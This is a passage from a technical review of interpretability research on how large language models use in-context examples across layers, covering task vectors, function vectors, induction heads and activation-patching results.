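*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly checking the direction of attention. The models had to name a thing from its description, such as "moon" from "Earth's natural satellite", after up to 48 examples. Most of the results are for the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B with 24 examples.

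To find the heads that mattered, they corrupted the descriptions or labels in the examples, restored one head's output at a time from an intact run, and measured how far the right word's probability recovered. The heads with a significant effect were concentrated in layers 17 to 40. Before about layer 38, these heads attended mostly to the examples. Beyond about layer 40, their attention shifted to the query and to the arrow at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. A head that attends to the arrow from that position is reading the position's own accumulated state.

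This is the opposite of the shift that Bronzini and colleagues proposed. If Llama 2's late heads behave this way in a decoding run, they shift attention toward "x" and the marker after it. That would fit the stock replies about the marker better than it fits the Beatles text. But Xu and colleagues averaged over selected heads in runs with a readable query, so other heads could still shift attention toward the examples, especially when the query is unreadable.

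A second experiment shows when the information from the examples has arrived. Xu and colleagues identified a set of directions that the middle and late layers share, and copied only that part of the last position's state from an intact run into a corrupted one. They scored the recovery as

(log p(patched) − log p(corrupted)) / (log p(intact) − log p(corrupted))

where p is the probability of the right word. With corrupted example descriptions, recovery peaked at 91% around layer 40 and then declined. With a corrupted query, it peaked at 98% around layer 42 and was still 82% at layer 78. Most of what the examples contribute is therefore in the state by mid-depth. The decline after layer 40 suggests that the corrupted examples had affected the late layers in ways the patch could not undo, so their influence doesn't stop completely at the halfway point.

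### How a task can fit in one vector

A model can stop reading its examples if it has stored the task somewhere else. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that it compresses them into a single vector. With S for the examples and x for the query, they write the model's output as

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

The lower layers compute the task vector A(S), and the upper layers, f, apply it to x without returning to S.

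To test this, they showed the model pairs such as "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →". They took the state at the last arrow after a middle layer and inserted it at the same layer of a run that contained only "Corn →". The model could still answer "Yellow" without any examples in the second run. Across 18 simple tasks, this method kept 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting. Without the inserted state, accuracy was 10–20%.

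The inserted vector usually determined the output even when it conflicted with examples still in the prompt. In one test, the examples demonstrated finding the next letter of the alphabet while the vector encoded conversion to upper case, and the model performed the vector's task in 77% of cases. The figures for two other pairs of tasks were 78% and 95%. Later layers can evidently rely on the compressed representation of the task even when they can attend to the examples, at least for tasks with one-token answers, the only kind Hendel and colleagues tested.

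In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output over prompts for a task, then substituted that average for the head's output when the model was given examples with shuffled answers. If the substitution made the right answer more probable, the head carried information about the task. GPT-J's function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect. These heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

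When Todd and colleagues added the vector at layer 9 of GPT-J, with no examples in the prompt, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the same method raised it from 8.2% to 83.8%. The benefit dropped sharply when they added the vector in late layers, which suggests that the vector starts a computation and does not contain the answer. Nadaf found an even wider gap in six newer models, where the vectors worked best when added at layers 2 to 8, more than 20 layers before the logit lens could decode the answers.

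The vector into which a model compresses a task may still carry traces of particular examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples and works like one representative example. If so, content such as "Beatles" could reach the answer position along with the format, and leakage would not require unusual attention in the last layers.

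The heads that carry function vectors are mostly not induction heads. In seven of the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt examined, no head ranked in the top 2% for both roles, and function vector heads tended to sit slightly deeper. In the Pythia models, though, many strong function vector heads started out as induction heads earlier in training, while none changed in the other direction. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and strong function vector heads after about 16,000.

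The case is weaker for Llama 2, for two reasons. Yin and Steinhardt measured unusually low function vector scores in the 7-billion-parameter version, and could only guess that its architecture was responsible. The choice of heads also depends on the search method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their outputs deviate from a predicted average. On one task, its method and Todd and colleagues' agreed on only two heads out of ten.

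### Classification: encode, merge, retrieve

Classification differs from translation in that the answer is usually a word the examples already contain. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, describe three steps for this case:

1. The model encodes each input text at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Sentiment:".
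2. It merges that encoding into the label token, which then represents both the text and its label.
3. At the query's own colon, attention heads find labels whose texts resemble the query and copy them.

The third step is essentially an induction head that matches meanings instead of identical tokens. To see where it happens, Cho and colleagues blocked attention from the query's colon to the labels in Llama 3 8B, starting at the first layer. Accuracy with four examples was 68.6% before blocking. Blocking the lowest quarter of the layers reduced it by 5.1 points, the lowest half by 10.0 and all layers by 10.2. Leaving this attention intact in the upper half therefore recovered only 0.2 points. This shows that late retrieval can't replace early retrieval, though it may still have an effect when early retrieval is intact. Removing the examples altogether reduced accuracy by 17.9 points, so attention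 from the colon to the labels can't account for all of their benefit.

*Label Words are Anchors* (2023) also reports that label words gather information from the examples in shallow layers, but it concludes that the model extracts this information for its final prediction in deep layers. This disagreement may be partly about which layers count as deep.

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, give stronger evidence that the examples can contribute late. They ran the same kind of question with two sets of labels, "true" and "false" in one prompt and "cat" and "dog" in the other. Then they replaced the state at the last token of the cat/dog run with the state from the true/false run. In Gemma 7B, a swap around layers 18 to 20 of 28 most often produced "cat" when the true/false run's answer had been "true". The inserted state came from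 a run in which "cat" was not a label, so the remaining layers must have obtained it through attention, either from the examples or from query tokens that had already attended to them.

So in the last third of this network, attention can still supply words from the prompt to a state from elsewhere. This parallels the Beatles text much more closely than anything in the translation experiments does. It is also part of normal, successful processing, in which the model has already computed the answer and attention retrieves the word for it.

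The examples' format may matter more than their content at this point. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) restricted which example tokens a test sentence could attend to, always leaving the labels visible. Llama 2 7B averaged 36.0% without examples and 70.7% with full access to them. It averaged 67.3% when only the labels and template tokens such as "Article:" and "Answer:" were visible, and 37.9% when only the labels and content words were. The template tokens already contained information from the content around them. Attention to the brackets and relation names in Bronzini and colleagues' examples could therefore be useful.

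### Needing the examples and being swayed by them

These results are compatible with late heads doing harm when the labels are false. Hiding the examples tests whether the model can still answer correctly without them, while false labels test whether the examples can change its answer. Suppose the lower layers favour the right label by 2 logits, and late heads add 3 to whichever label the examples support. Hiding the examples from the late heads would leave the right label ahead by 2, but false labels would put the wrong label ahead by 1.

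| Labels in the prompt | Lead of the right label with late heads | Without late heads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| False | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |

The late heads look redundant when the examples are labeled correctly, because the model gives the same answer with or without them, but they turn a right answer into a wrong one when the labels are false. GPT-J's results follow this pattern.

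*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar separation with distracting sentences instead of examples. Masking a shared set of heads that let such sentences influence the answer lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points when there was no distracting context. With distracting context, masking these heads improved accuracy in five of six models, by 1.5 to 7.9 points.

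Heads can also differ in what they take from the examples. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, separate heads that recognise the set of possible labels from heads that pick the right one. Their recognition score is the length of the part of a head's output that lies in the space spanned by the labels' output directions. Their score for picking the right label is the head's average preference for that label over the others, divided by that length. A head that raises "positive" and "negative" equally can score high on recognition but gets zero for picking the right label. In Llama 3 8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for picking the right label. Yang, Cho and Inoue suggest that this helps explain why some studies find induction heads helpful and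 others find false induction heads.

In translation, copying an answer from the examples is almost never right, since the new sentence needs new words. The model mainly needs to get the task and the target language from the examples, and a compact vector could plausibly hold both. In classification, the right answer is usually in the prompt, so copying is a sensible strategy unless the labels are false. Bronzini and colleagues' decoding task combines the two, since the model can copy the verdict "true" and relation names such as CapitalOf from the examples, but not the facts about the claim.

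### Why the boundary moves

The depth at which the examples have done most of their work varies a good deal between experiments.

| Model | Task | What changes | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | translation into English | examples no longer needed | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | translation into French | examples no longer needed | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | naming from descriptions | important heads turn to the query | 50% |
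| BLOOM 3B | translation | examples no longer needed | 50–67% |
| StarCoder2 3B | programming | examples no longer needed | 63% |
| Gemma 7B | inference between sentences | answer formed, label word still to come | 64–71% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | translation | examples no longer needed | 78% |

Some of the variation probably arises because English dominates the training data of most of these models, which would make translation into English easier to set up. But GPT-Neo needs to attend to its examples until a much later layer than BLOOM, a model of similar size. Sia and colleagues could not explain this difference by size or architecture, and suspected the training data. It is also unclear why Mistral depends on late processing for reading comprehension when Llama 2 does not.

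The measures also detect different events. A plateau shows the layer at which the model no longer needs the examples, the best layer for adding a vector shows where the model can use one, and a shift in attention shows where certain heads attend. Todd and colleagues added their vectors a third of the way up the network, and Nadaf's vectors worked best near the bottom, but the two studies extracted the vectors differently and used different models.

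Llama 2's decoding failures start later than most of these boundaries, but the failures depend on the layer the hidden state was taken from, while the boundaries are layers in the run that reads the examples. None of these experiments uses a query as strange as a late hidden state inserted in place of a letter. A model that has extracted the task by mid-depth may stop needing its examples only because its query is usable.
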